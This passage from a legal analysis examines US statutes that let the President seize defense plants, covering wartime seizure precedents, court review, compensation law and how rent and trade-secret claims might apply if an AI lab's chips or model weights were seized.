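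The third company, the Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, certainly refused, but it was objecting to the prices fixed by the Secretary of the Navy. The Revenue Act of 1943 let a department set its own price if it considered a supplier's price unreasonable, and let the President seize the plant if the supplier willfully refused to deliver at that price. Roosevelt ordered the seizure in October 1944, citing both that act and section 9, and people chosen by the Navy ran the plant until August 1945. A company can also lose its plant under the current statutes by holding out for a higher price.

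Three other seizures that cited section 9 involved poor performance. The Navy took over a Remington Rand plant in November 1943 because its parts for the Norden bombsight were late and of unacceptable quality. Within the next ten weeks, it also seized the Los Angeles Shipbuilding & Drydock Corporation and the York Safe & Lock Company. Both were behind schedule, and the shipyard's costs were also excessive. If the government had placed mandatory orders with these companies under today's Selective Service section, their failures would fit its wording well. The Navy held all three for most of a year or longer.

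None of these companies is known to have objected to making the goods at all, or to how the armed forces would use them. Smith & Wesson and S. A. Woods refused on principle, but their objection concerned unions. That difference matters when using these cases to predict what would happen if a company refused to supply the military for reasons of conscience.

At Woods the union wanted the government to step in, so the Army had willing workers from the first day. If a company refused an order on moral grounds, its employees might agree with the refusal. The officer in charge could replace the managers, as the Army did at Air Associates, but he could not make skilled employees stay. During the war the government could put pressure on workers. In a 1944 dispute over overtime in San Francisco's machine shops, it canceled workers' draft deferments and gasoline rations and withdrew their right to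 job referrals. There is no draft or rationing today, so an employee who quit a seized plant would risk much less.

Murray could take over at Woods because many companies knew how to run a machine shop. The government would have trouble finding a substitute if the only people who understood a production process worked for the company that had refused.

Fairchild and Grossman judged plant seizure "an unqualified success" as a practical way to keep up production. That verdict is fair for seizures during strikes, when the problem was usually getting people back to work and managers generally welcomed the help. It is less convincing for seizures from hostile owners, since the Woods seizure was long and costly. Their book is the Army's own history, although they write candidly about the Army's failures.

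Companies refused few orders, perhaps because they wanted to avoid seizure or because most manufacturers wanted the business and supported the war. A list of completed seizures does not show how many companies gave in beforehand, so the power may have had more effect than three cases suggest.

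## How courts review a seizure

Courts do not appear to have ruled on a seizure under either current statute. The two closest cases are older and had opposite results. In 1944 a federal judge upheld the seizure of the Ken-Rad plants, for which President Roosevelt had cited a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered without citing a statute.

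### Ken-Rad v. Badeau

The dispute at Ken-Rad began when the company refused a National War Labor Board order to change its wages. Roosevelt found that a labor disturbance threatened to interrupt production and ordered the War Department to take over the plants. Ken-Rad sued Colonel Badeau, the officer in charge, and asked for a permanent injunction, a court order that would have made him give them up.

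The company mostly attacked the board's wage order. It argued that the board had denied it a hearing, made rules without the power to do so, shortened the training period for beginners, backdated the raise, let employee representatives take part in the decision, and set wages so high that they amounted to confiscation. The workers were threatening to strike only because Ken-Rad would not obey this order. The company reasoned that if the order was invalid, the seizure must be too.

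The government replied that Judge Swinford could not hear the case because the suit was really against the United States, which had not agreed to be sued, and because Badeau was only following orders. Swinford rejected both points, because a court can stop an officer acting without legal authority, whether or not his superiors are parties to the case.

On the merits, Swinford asked only whether the President had acted arbitrarily, and he put the burden of proof on the company. He found ample evidence of a threatened strike. The President could rely on his own investigation instead of the board's findings, so the seizure could be lawful even if the wage order was not. Any fault in the wage order would matter later, in deciding how much the government owed. Swinford ruled on May 9, 1944, 26 days after Roosevelt signed the seizure order.

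Ken-Rad might have done better to argue from the statute's wording. The law required the President to find that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted production, but Roosevelt had found only a threatened interruption. The government could have replied that a later clause in the same section mentioned plants taken because of a "threatened strike". Swinford quoted the whole section but did not discuss the difference.

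Late in the case, Ken-Rad seemed willing to let the Army stay if it did not put the raise into effect. Swinford would not separate the two questions, reasoning that if the President could lawfully take the plants, he could also set the terms for running them. A company that loses its case against a seizure is therefore unlikely to get a judge to supervise what the government does with the plant.

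Swinford added that in a declared war the Constitution would have allowed the seizure even without a statute. The steel case makes that view doubtful. His reasoning about the statute is still useful to the government, but other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge, and he was writing during wartime, a month before the Normandy landings.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, whose recommendations did not settle it. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before a nationwide strike was due to start, he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon they used contained steel.

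Two statutes then let the President take property for defense needs. They were section 18 (today's Selective Service section) and Title II of the Defense Production Act (the requisition title, which expired the following year). The government admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either. According to the Supreme Court, its lawyers called the Title II procedure for taking real estate "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They gave no reason for not using section 18.

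Truman probably did not use section 18 because a seizure under it has to begin with an order, and the government had not placed any section 18 orders with these mills. The companies therefore had no such order to refuse, and the strike was only hours away. Section 18 also covers only goods for the armed forces and the atomic energy program, while Truman wanted to keep steel flowing to the whole economy.

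The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Black mentioned section 18 and Title II only to say that the government had not met their conditions. He gave more weight to a vote in 1947, when Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the President seize industries to prevent strikes.

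The other justices in the majority wrote separately, and several said more about the unused statutes. Justice Burton observed that section 18 applied to plants that had failed to fill certain defense orders, and that nobody had placed such orders here. Justice Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures. Congress had set limits every time, such as requiring a refused order or failed negotiations with the owner before a seizure. In his view, a President "could not ignore the specific limitations of prior seizure statutes".

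Justice Clark, who had been Truman's Attorney General, thought a President might seize property in a grave emergency if Congress had not told him how to deal with it. In this case Congress had provided procedures, so Truman had to follow them. Clark discussed section 18 at more length than any of his colleagues, and three of his points would help the government today:

- The words "refuses or fails" in section 18 are "significantly broader" than the wording of the 1916 and 1940 laws, which covered only refusals.
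- The government could apparently have ordered the steel it needed for defense and had the mills ship it straight to the makers of planes, tanks and munitions.
- The orders did not have to take up a plant's whole capacity before the President could seize the plant.

The last point supports the reading that a company can lose a large plant over a small unfilled order. A company could answer that Clark wrote only for himself, on a question neither side had argued, and that Congress added the $25 million limit two decades later.

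Clark also reported that in 1918 the War Department served Federal Enameling with a mandatory order and seized its plant the same day, and that it apparently did the same to Mosler Safe. (He dated the Federal Enameling seizure September 13, ten days earlier than Frankfurter's list does.) Smith & Wesson, too, he reported, had failed to deliver under a mandatory order issued the week before the Army took its plant. If so, the War Department may have used an order for guns as a legal basis for a seizure that was really about labor.

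Chief Justice Vinson, joined by Justices Reed and Minton, dissented and drew the opposite conclusion from section 18 and Title II. He argued that if Congress let the President seize a plant over a single unfilled order, it could hardly have meant to forbid a seizure that the whole defense program depended on. He cited Ken-Rad as support. His argument failed in 1952, but it shows that the dissenters also accepted section 18 as a working seizure law. None of the nine justices suggested that section 18 was unconstitutional.

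### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's concurrence. He wrote that a President's power depends on how his action relates to what Congress has done, and he described three situations. The table gives examples of how they apply to seizures today.

| Position of Congress | Strength of the President's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action | Strongest, because he has his own powers and all that Congress can give him | The President seizes an ammunition plant after its owner refuses a valid $10 million order under section 18 |
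| Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, and likely to depend on events | Few clear examples, because Congress has passed so many laws on seizures |
| The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied | Weakest, because he has only his own powers, less any that Congress has over the subject | The President seizes a plant after its owner refuses a $40 million section 18 order that Congress was never told about |

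Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Truman had not used the methods Congress had provided for getting supplies and dealing with strikes. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions and the widest latitude of judicial interpretation" behind it, and that anyone challenging it would carry a heavy burden of persuasion.

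A seizure that meets every condition of section 18 or the Title 10 section is therefore about as legally secure as presidential action can be. The company could still argue that the seizure violated a constitutional right, but not that the President had exercised Congress's power. If the government skips a step, the same seizure may be in the weakest legal position. For example, an agency that places a section 18 order above $25 million without the required notice and waiting period is doing what Congress prohibited. Seizing a plant because its owner refused an ordinary Defense Production Act order would probably be just as weak legally, since Congress chose to let that act's requisition title expire.

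The two sides would disagree about when Jackson's presumption begins to apply. The government would use it to resolve ambiguities in the statute in its favor. A company would answer that the presumption protects only a seizure that Congress authorized, so the court must first decide, without any presumption, whether the statute covers the case. The company's view is more logical. But when there is a statute on seizures and the President cites national security, judges may well resolve a close question of wording in his favor.

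The government could also rely on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Supreme Court distinguished a President who acts without any statutory authority, as Truman did, from one who exceeds the authority a statute gives him, and said that exceeding a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It also held that when Congress leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts cannot review how he used that discretion. *Dalton* would make it very hard to challenge the President's judgment that national security requires prompt delivery. It would help the government less if an agency had skipped the notice to Congress, because the President has no discretion over whether to give notice. A company could still argue, as Ken-Rad did, that the officer occupying its plant had no legal authority to be there.

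### What a company could contest today

A company's best chance is to show that there was no valid order. A judge can check most of the requirements from documents, without second-guessing the President about military needs: whether the agency told the company which law it was using, whether the official had the authority to place the order, whether Congress had authorized the purchase, and whether an order above $25 million had gone through the waiting period.

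The company could also deny that it had refused. An offer to deliver late would help it under the Title 10 section, which requires a refusal, but much less under section 18, which also covers failure to comply. A company that wants to preserve this argument should answer the order in writing, say exactly what it can deliver and when, and avoid any general statement that it will not comply.

A company could challenge the President's finding in two ways. It could argue that no one with authority made the finding, a question of fact that the government can answer by producing a signed document. Without one, the order is vulnerable. The company could also argue that the finding was wrong, but this would be much harder. Swinford would have set aside only an arbitrary finding, and under *Dalton*, courts today might not do even that. Whether judges can review a claim that war is imminent is a separate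 dispute, and the government has the better precedents there too.

The fourth question is whether the statute covers the plant. The main example is Montgomery Ward, which Roosevelt seized for a second time in December 1944. The law then applied to facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Ward sold goods that other companies made. This time the government itself asked a court to rule that the seizure was lawful. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (District Court, N.D. Illinois, 1945), the company answered that Roosevelt was using seizure to enforce labor board orders that were only advisory.

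The trial judge ruled for Ward, holding that the law did not cover retailers. An appeals court reversed that ruling, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The Supreme Court later set aside the appeals court's ruling because the government had returned the properties, leaving nothing to decide. The case therefore left no settled precedent, but it shows that judges will examine what kind of business a seizure law covers, even during a war.

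### Whether to comply first or refuse

If a company thinks a mandatory order is invalid, its safest course is to comply under protest. The company starts filling the order, states in writing that it disputes the order's validity, and asks a federal court to block it. Because the company has not refused, the government has no ground for seizure or prosecution. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought this the most likely course for a company that wanted to fight a Defense Production Act order, since refusing one is a crime. The two seizure statutes carry heavier penalties, so a company fighting an order under either has even more reason to comply under protest.

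The usual sequence in court is:

1. The company sues the officials responsible for the order, since courts avoid issuing injunctions against the President himself. Since 1976 a federal law has waived the government's immunity from most suits that do not ask for money, so officials could no longer rely on the objection that Badeau raised.
2. It asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days to keep things as they are. Such an order usually lasts no more than two weeks unless the judge extends it.
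3. It asks for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the judge decides the case.
4. The side that loses appeals and may ask a higher court to suspend the ruling in the meantime.

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must normally show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Such harm is easier to show for a seizure than for an order. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies could claim compensation afterward. Black replied that the damage from the government taking over a working business would be hard to measure, and that the companies might not be able to recover anything for an unlawful seizure. A company that only has to sell goods at a fair price has a weaker claim and would need to show some other harm, such as the permanent loss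 of customers.

The public interest would be the government's strongest argument, especially during fighting. Frankfurter accepted that a "commanding public interest" can defeat an injunction, but he would not let it decide the steel case. He reasoned that the government invokes a great public interest whenever it claims an unusual power, so judges who deferred to that interest would never examine the power. He added that where Congress had already weighed the competing interests, a judge should not weigh them again. A company could use this argument whenever the government skipped a step that Congress required.

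A company that complies under protest may have to deliver everything before the court rules, and some deliveries are impossible to undo. If it objects to how the armed forces would use the goods, winning the case a year later may help it very little. Such a company needs a restraining order before the delivery date, so it should sue as soon as the defense order arrives.

Refusing first is much riskier. The government does not need a court's permission to seize a plant, and it could do so on the day of the refusal, as it did in 1918. The company would then have to sue to get its plant back. It could also be prosecuted, although it could argue at trial that the order was invalid. (Under the price controls of the Second World War, Congress took that defense away from people who had not first gone to a special court, but it has not done so here.) If the judge upheld the order, the company's executives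 could be convicted even if the company had sincerely believed the order was invalid.

A restraining order reduces this risk but may not remove it. While the restraining order is in force, the officials it names cannot punish the company for refusing the defense order. If a higher court later reverses the judge, the government might try to prosecute the company for refusing during that period. The Supreme Court has never settled whether it could.

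A company that has already lost its plant can also obey the seizure order under protest, as the steel companies did in 1952. Truman's order left their managers in place, and the company presidents ran the mills for the government while their lawyers sued Sawyer. On April 30 the trial judge ordered the government to return the mills, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled in June, 55 days after the seizure. That was extremely fast for a case that went through three courts, and a company in a less famous dispute can expect to wait longer.

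### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Even if the government followed every step, a company might argue that Congress never meant such an old law to allow so large an intrusion. This argument relies on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2023 when it held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of student debt.

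A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the President "regulate" imports after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it in 2025 to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In the newest ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts explained that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress does not normally delegate its power to tax by authorizing someone to "regulate".

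All six agreed on that reading of the text, but they "fractured sharply" over the major questions doctrine, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

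Several points in Roberts's discussion would help a company facing seizure. He refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, and he quoted Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that no President had used the 1977 act for tariffs in nearly fifty years, and that Congress uses explicit words and strict limits when it lets the President set tariffs. In a separate opinion, Gorsuch traced the demand for clear authority back to English cases about seizures. In a 1786 case, a knife makers' company had seized a man's forks under its own bylaw. The judges held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly given the company that power.

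A company would argue that the seizure statutes deserve the same caution. No President is known to have taken a plant under section 18 since Congress enacted it in 1948. On the government's reading, a company could lose all of its plants for refusing one small order. Frankfurter's list of limited seizure laws resembles Roberts's list of limited tariff laws, and it suggests that Congress does not grant this power lightly.

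The government has a strong reply. The 1977 act does not mention tariffs, but section 18 expressly authorizes the President "to take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility". The statutes also limit the power, for example by requiring an order and a default. The power is not new either, since Roosevelt and Truman together cited an earlier version of section 18 in 46 seizures. Rozenshtein similarly notes that Congress expressly authorized some kinds of compulsion in the Defense Production Act, but he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

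The government could add that the tariff ruling concerned the power to tax, which belongs to Congress alone in peacetime. Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give the President broad authority in many matters of national security, and he left open how the doctrine applies to them. A company could respond that the power to take private property also belongs to Congress, as the steel case shows. But Congress exercised that power here when it passed the two statutes.

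The reply should win in a typical seizure case. If a shell manufacturer refuses a valid order for shells and the President takes over its factory, the statute plainly covers the seizure, and the doctrine doesn't change the result. The company's argument is stronger where the statute's wording is unclear. A judge might use the doctrine to limit what counts as an "article" or a "plant", to restrict a seized plant to making the goods in the original order, or to stop the government from using a trivial order to take over an entire industry.

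Even then, a company would be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone. Three of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs did not use it. The three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, have applied it in domestic cases. But Kavanaugh, in a dissent the other two joined, would have made an exception for foreign affairs, and the government would seek the same exception for military supply. An argument from the ordinary meaning of the statute could appeal to all nine justices, so the company's lawyers should put it first.

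## What the government must pay

The government must pay a company whether the company fills a mandatory order or loses its plant. Both statutes in the U.S. Code require rent for a seized plant and "fair and just compensation" for goods. Congress did not define a fair price or a fair rent, but courts would almost certainly measure both by the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires whenever the government takes private property for public use.

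### Disputes over the price

Both statutes make a company deliver before it can contest the price. Under the Selective Service section, if negotiations fail, the company must deliver with no price set, and the section does not require the agency to pay part of the bill in the meantime. Under the Title 10 section, the company at least has a price set by the head of the department.

The government's price is not final, because the U.S. Code separately entitles the company to fair and just compensation. Suppose a department orders 1,000 servers at $300,000 each when the market price is $400,000. The company must deliver them for $300 million, but it can then sue for the other $100 million. It should protest in writing when it accepts payment, because the government may otherwise argue that it agreed to the price.

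Rent is harder to settle, since Congress did not name anyone to set it. Other seizure laws include a procedure for settling payment. Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 required the President to determine the compensation promptly. Under a 1941 requisition law, an owner who thought the government had paid too little could sue for more. The U.S. Code (2015) also lets the government take over licensed power projects for the safety of the United States, and a commission sets the payment. The two current statutes have no such procedure and no deadline, so a court must set the rent if the owner and the government cannot agree.

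### General Motors and the price of a short stay

In June 1942 the War Department took about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse for a year. General Motors, which held the building on a twenty-year lease and stored car parts there, tore out its bins and cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly what empty warehouse space cost on a long lease. General Motors offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, and it still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

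In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), Justice Owen Roberts based compensation on what a long-term tenant would charge someone to move in for a short time, not on the long-lease price. Such a tenant would want to recover the cost of moving out, so the company could use its moving costs as evidence of what it would charge. The government also had to pay separately for the fixtures, but not for lost goodwill or harm to the company's business.

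### Kimball Laundry and lost customers

Four years later the Court made an exception for some lost business. The Army had taken over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. The Army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the Kimball brothers stayed on as manager. The laundry had no other plant, so it stopped serving its own customers. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the loss of customers, and the jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear.

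In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government had to compensate the Kimballs for lost customer relationships after the Army temporarily took their laundry. When the government takes a building permanently, the owner can move and try to keep the customers, so the government has not taken them. The Kimballs had to wait because the Army might return their plant at any time, and opening a second laundry would have left them with two. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the government had in practice taken over their customer relationships, and that it did not matter that the Army had no use for them.

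He required the laundry to show by "solid evidence" that a buyer would have paid something for its customer base beyond the value of the plant. He also limited recovery to what the customer base was worth during the occupation. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the government was paying for something it had never used.

### Pewee Coal and operating losses

The third case concerned a coal mine that lost $36,128.96 while the government held it. The government took most of the country's coal mines on May 1, 1943, to prevent a strike, and kept the Pewee company's mine until October 12. According to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950), the government appointed the company's president as operating manager and told him to keep running the mine. The Court of Claims awarded the company only $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that a War Labor Board decision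 had called for.

The Supreme Court upheld that award in 1951, again by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on the reason. In the opinion reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Black wrote for four justices that the government had become the proprietor, so it was entitled to the profits and had to bear the losses, even those the company would have suffered anyway. Justice Reed, the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses its own actions had caused. Otherwise, he warned, it would have to cover the deficits of every failing railroad it took over in an emergency. The four dissenters would have awarded the company nothing. Lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports a divided ruling, which here is Reed's.

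These decisions help a company only if the government takes possession of something. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to war production. According to FindLaw's summary of the later lawsuit, the board did not occupy the mines. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. Ordering a lab to switch off a cluster might therefore cost the government much less than seizing the cluster.

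### Where a company sues, and how long it waits

In the General Motors and Kimball cases, the government went to court to condemn the property. After a seizure under either of today's statutes, the company would have to start the case. It would sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington under the Tucker Act, which lets people claim money from the United States. That court has no juries, and a company generally has six years to file.

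Payment can take years. Pewee got its mine back in October 1943, but the Supreme Court did not confirm its award of $2,241.26 until April 1951, seven and a half years later. The government seized the mine again after the war and held it until June 30, 1947. The company's suit over the later seizures, also called *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, was still in court in 1958.

Interest makes up for some of the delay. The Kimballs received 6 percent interest on each year's rent from the start of that year. At that rate, simple interest on $4.4 billion over a seven-year wait would be about $1.8 billion.

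### A year's rent for 100,000 chips

If the government seized a cluster of 100,000 AI chips and kept it for a year, it would take 876 million chip-hours (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours). The table uses median listed prices for November 2026 from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026). The H100 is an older Nvidia chip and the B300 a much newer one. On-demand customers can leave at any time, while reserved customers commit to a fixed period.

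| Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour | Rent for the year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | $2.9 billion |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | $3.4 billion |
| B300, reserved | $5.02 | $4.4 billion |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | $8.2 billion |

The General Motors rule could be worth billions of dollars to the owner of a B300 cluster. The owner would argue that a government that can leave at any time should pay the on-demand price. The government would answer that nobody rents 100,000 chips for a year at the listed hourly rate, and that large customers negotiate discounts that Sarı does not count.

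Actual contracts show a similar gap. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the price of three- to six-month deals at about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year deals. If 100,000 of the newest chips need about 200 megawatts, the cluster would rent for $8 billion a year at the short-term price and $1.9 billion to $3.7 billion at the five-year price. The rent for a one-year seizure falls between these, so $4.4 billion is a reasonable middle estimate.

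The payment also depends on the date of the seizure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. If rents keep falling, a seizure in the spring would cost less than one in December. Listed prices include electricity, so the government could also deduct its own running costs, but 200 megawatts for a year costs only about $120 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

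A lab that rents its chips would have to share the compensation with their owner. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant who loses the whole remainder of a lease gets the market value of that remainder, minus the rent still due. A lab paying $4 per chip-hour when the market price is $5.02 would have a claim worth about $890 million a year. It would get nothing if the market price fell to $4 or if a clause in the lease ended it on condemnation. If the government took the chips for only part of the lease, the General Motors rule would apply instead, and the lab would receive more.

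SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October the two companies' agreements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A year at full delivery would cost about $37 billion.

### The added claim for lost customers

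To claim for lost customers, a lab would have to show that, like the Kimballs, it had no other way to serve them. That would be difficult if it lost one cluster and kept several others. It might also be able to rent replacement chips, especially while other companies have unsold servers. Large labs have a lot of other capacity. Anthropic, for example, plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026).

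Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much customer business the lab might lose. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 55 percent of it on compute and infrastructure (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). At that ratio, a cluster costing $4.4 billion a year supports about $8 billion of annual revenue, leaving $3.6 billion after the cost of the cluster. If staff, sales and other costs took half of that, a lab that could prove its loss could claim up to $1.8 billion a year for lost customer business, on top of $4.4 billion in rent.

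The lab could not add the same claim to rent of $8.2 billion. Frankfurter allowed payment only for earnings beyond what the physical property would normally bring in, and rent that high would already exceed the revenue from the cluster. The lab would probably also get nothing for customers who never came back after the seizure, since the Kimballs could recover only for the period of the occupation. That might be an AI lab's biggest loss, because its customers can switch to a rival in a day.

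The Pewee decision would matter if the government ran the lab's whole business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost only about $9 billion in that period, so most of the loss must have come from something else, perhaps accounting charges that a court would not count as operating losses. The government would have to cover all of the remaining operating loss on Black's view, but only the losses it had added on Reed's.

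### Model weights that lose value

Suppose the seizure also covered the weights of the lab's best model, and the lab could not use them anywhere for a year. By the time it got them back, rivals might have released a better model. If the weights were worth $10 billion at the start and $4 billion at the end, the lab would want the $6 billion difference.

The Kimballs asked for the difference between their property's value before and after the seizure, and the Court refused. It required rent instead, because an owner whose property kept its value would otherwise receive nothing. Rent can still reflect the decline, since someone leasing out an asset that loses value quickly charges enough to cover the loss. Adding a 10 percent return on the original $10 billion brings the rent to $7 billion. The government would object that the rivals caused the loss in value. The lab could answer, more persuasively,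 that without the seizure it would have sold access to the model during the model's most valuable year.

The lab could not collect for both the weights and the customers, because the weights get their value from the customers' payments. The table combines the claims without counting that income twice. It uses the reserved B300 price for the lower figure and the on-demand price for the higher one.

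| What the lab loses for a year | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| The chips only | $4.4 billion | $8.2 billion |
| The chips and the customers they served | $6.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| The chips and all use of the model | $11.4 billion | $15.2 billion |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed $10 billion value, because labs rarely sell their best models outright and so there is no market price. It also assumes that the government took the only usable copy. If the government let the lab keep a copy and continue selling access from its other data centers, it could avoid most of that bill and owe something closer to a license fee.

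### Copying or disclosing the weights

Weights raise a separate question because the government could return the plant but keep a copy of them. Congress has created specific ways to sue the government over patents, trademarks and copyrights, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted that an owner's options are less clear for trade secrets.

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The law let the agency use that data when judging competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. A secret is valuable because it excludes others, so an owner whose secret goes to others "has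 lost his property interest", even if the information is still useful to him.

Monsanto won on only some of its data. The law had promised confidentiality for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, so using or disclosing that data against the promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such promise for data it submitted earlier or later. The Court reasoned that a company has not suffered a taking if it knows the terms and still submits its data in exchange for permission to sell.

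A model's weights can be a trade secret if the lab has not published them, guards them, and gains an advantage from the secrecy. If the government ran secret weights inside a seized data center and left them there, the lab would still have its secret, and rent should cover the use. If officials kept a copy after returning the data center, the lab would have a good argument for a second payment, since rent covers only the period of possession. Giving the weights to a competitor or publishing them would be the clearest taking, because no one could make them secret again.

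The seizure statutes promise payment, which makes it hard to read them as a warning that the government may take property for free. The government might argue that the statutes have been public for decades, so no lab could reasonably have expected its weights to stay out of official hands. But unlike a seized company, Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for a benefit.

A claim for disclosure could be far larger than the rent. Parekh wrote in October that Anthropic was valued at around $2 trillion. If publication reduced that by 1 percent, the loss would be $20 billion. But a court would ask what a buyer would have paid for the secret, rather than simply award the fall in the company's value. The government would argue that a buyer would not have paid much, because newer models replace older ones so quickly.

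### Whether the cost would stop a seizure

Congress's regular defense appropriations for fiscal 2026 were roughly $840 billion, and every total in the table above is less than 2 percent of that. But Congress sets aside most of the money for particular programs, and in recent years it has let the Pentagon move only about $6 billion to $8 billion between accounts without a new law. A year's rent at the reserved price would use up most of that allowance, and the larger claims would exceed it.

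The Pentagon may not need the money in advance. Neither statute requires a deposit before the President takes possession, and the $25 million limit applies to orders, not to rent. The Constitution does not require advance payment either. In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an injunction against the Environmental Protection Agency because the company could sue for compensation afterward. If a lab wins its suit, the money normally comes from a permanent federal fund for court judgments, not from the Pentagon's budget, and it might arrive years after the officials who ordered the seizure have left government.

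Federal law generally forbids officials to commit the government to spending that Congress has not funded. A lab could argue that seizing its plant breaks this rule by creating an immediate, unfunded debt for rent. The government would reply that Congress authorized both the seizure and the payment. Courts do not seem to have decided this point for either statute, and a judge might hesitate to order a plant returned over a budgeting rule during a military emergency.

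The government would have to pay some costs immediately, such as the goods ordered and, if the agency runs the plant on government funds, electricity and staff. The agency would have to explain this spending to Congress. These pressures are more likely to shorten a seizure than to prevent it. Using 100,000 B300 chips for a week would cost about $84 million at the reserved price and $157 million on demand, which the Pentagon could easily afford.

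The delay in payment is harder on the lab. Zinner notes that Anthropic may still owe for compute it does not use, so a lab could lose the income from a cluster while still paying for it. A company with good credit could borrow while it waited for a judgment, but a financially weaker one might accept a low settlement or comply with the original order because it could not afford years in court.

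## Whether the statutes cover AI models, data centers and services

An AI lab's chips and servers are plainly "articles" and "products" under the two statutes. It is less clear whether model weights are. Access to a model that runs on the lab's own computers probably falls outside both statutes, because neither mentions services.

The statute limits both what the government may order and, if a company refuses, what kinds of place it may seize. An order for a model could therefore be valid without putting any data center at risk of seizure.

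### Model weights as articles, materials or products

The Selective Service section covers "articles or materials", and the Title 10 section covers "products or materials". Congress defined none of these words, so a court would look for their ordinary meaning at the time Congress used them.

The closest precedent on "articles" is a patent dispute over plastic dental aligners. ClearCorrect scanned models of patients' teeth in the United States. Its affiliate in Pakistan worked out how each tooth should move and sent back digital models over the internet, which ClearCorrect 3D-printed and used to mold the aligners. A competitor complained to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports of "articles" that infringe American patents. The Commission decided that the digital models were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them.

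In *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed that decision two to one. Chief Judge Prost wrote that "articles" meant "material things". She relied on dictionaries from around 1922, when Congress first used the word in that trade law, and on the law's remedies. Customs officers can seize an article or stop it at a port, but they cannot do either to an electronic transmission. Beise reported in *USA* (2016), a note on a patent law blog, that the full court declined to rehear the case.

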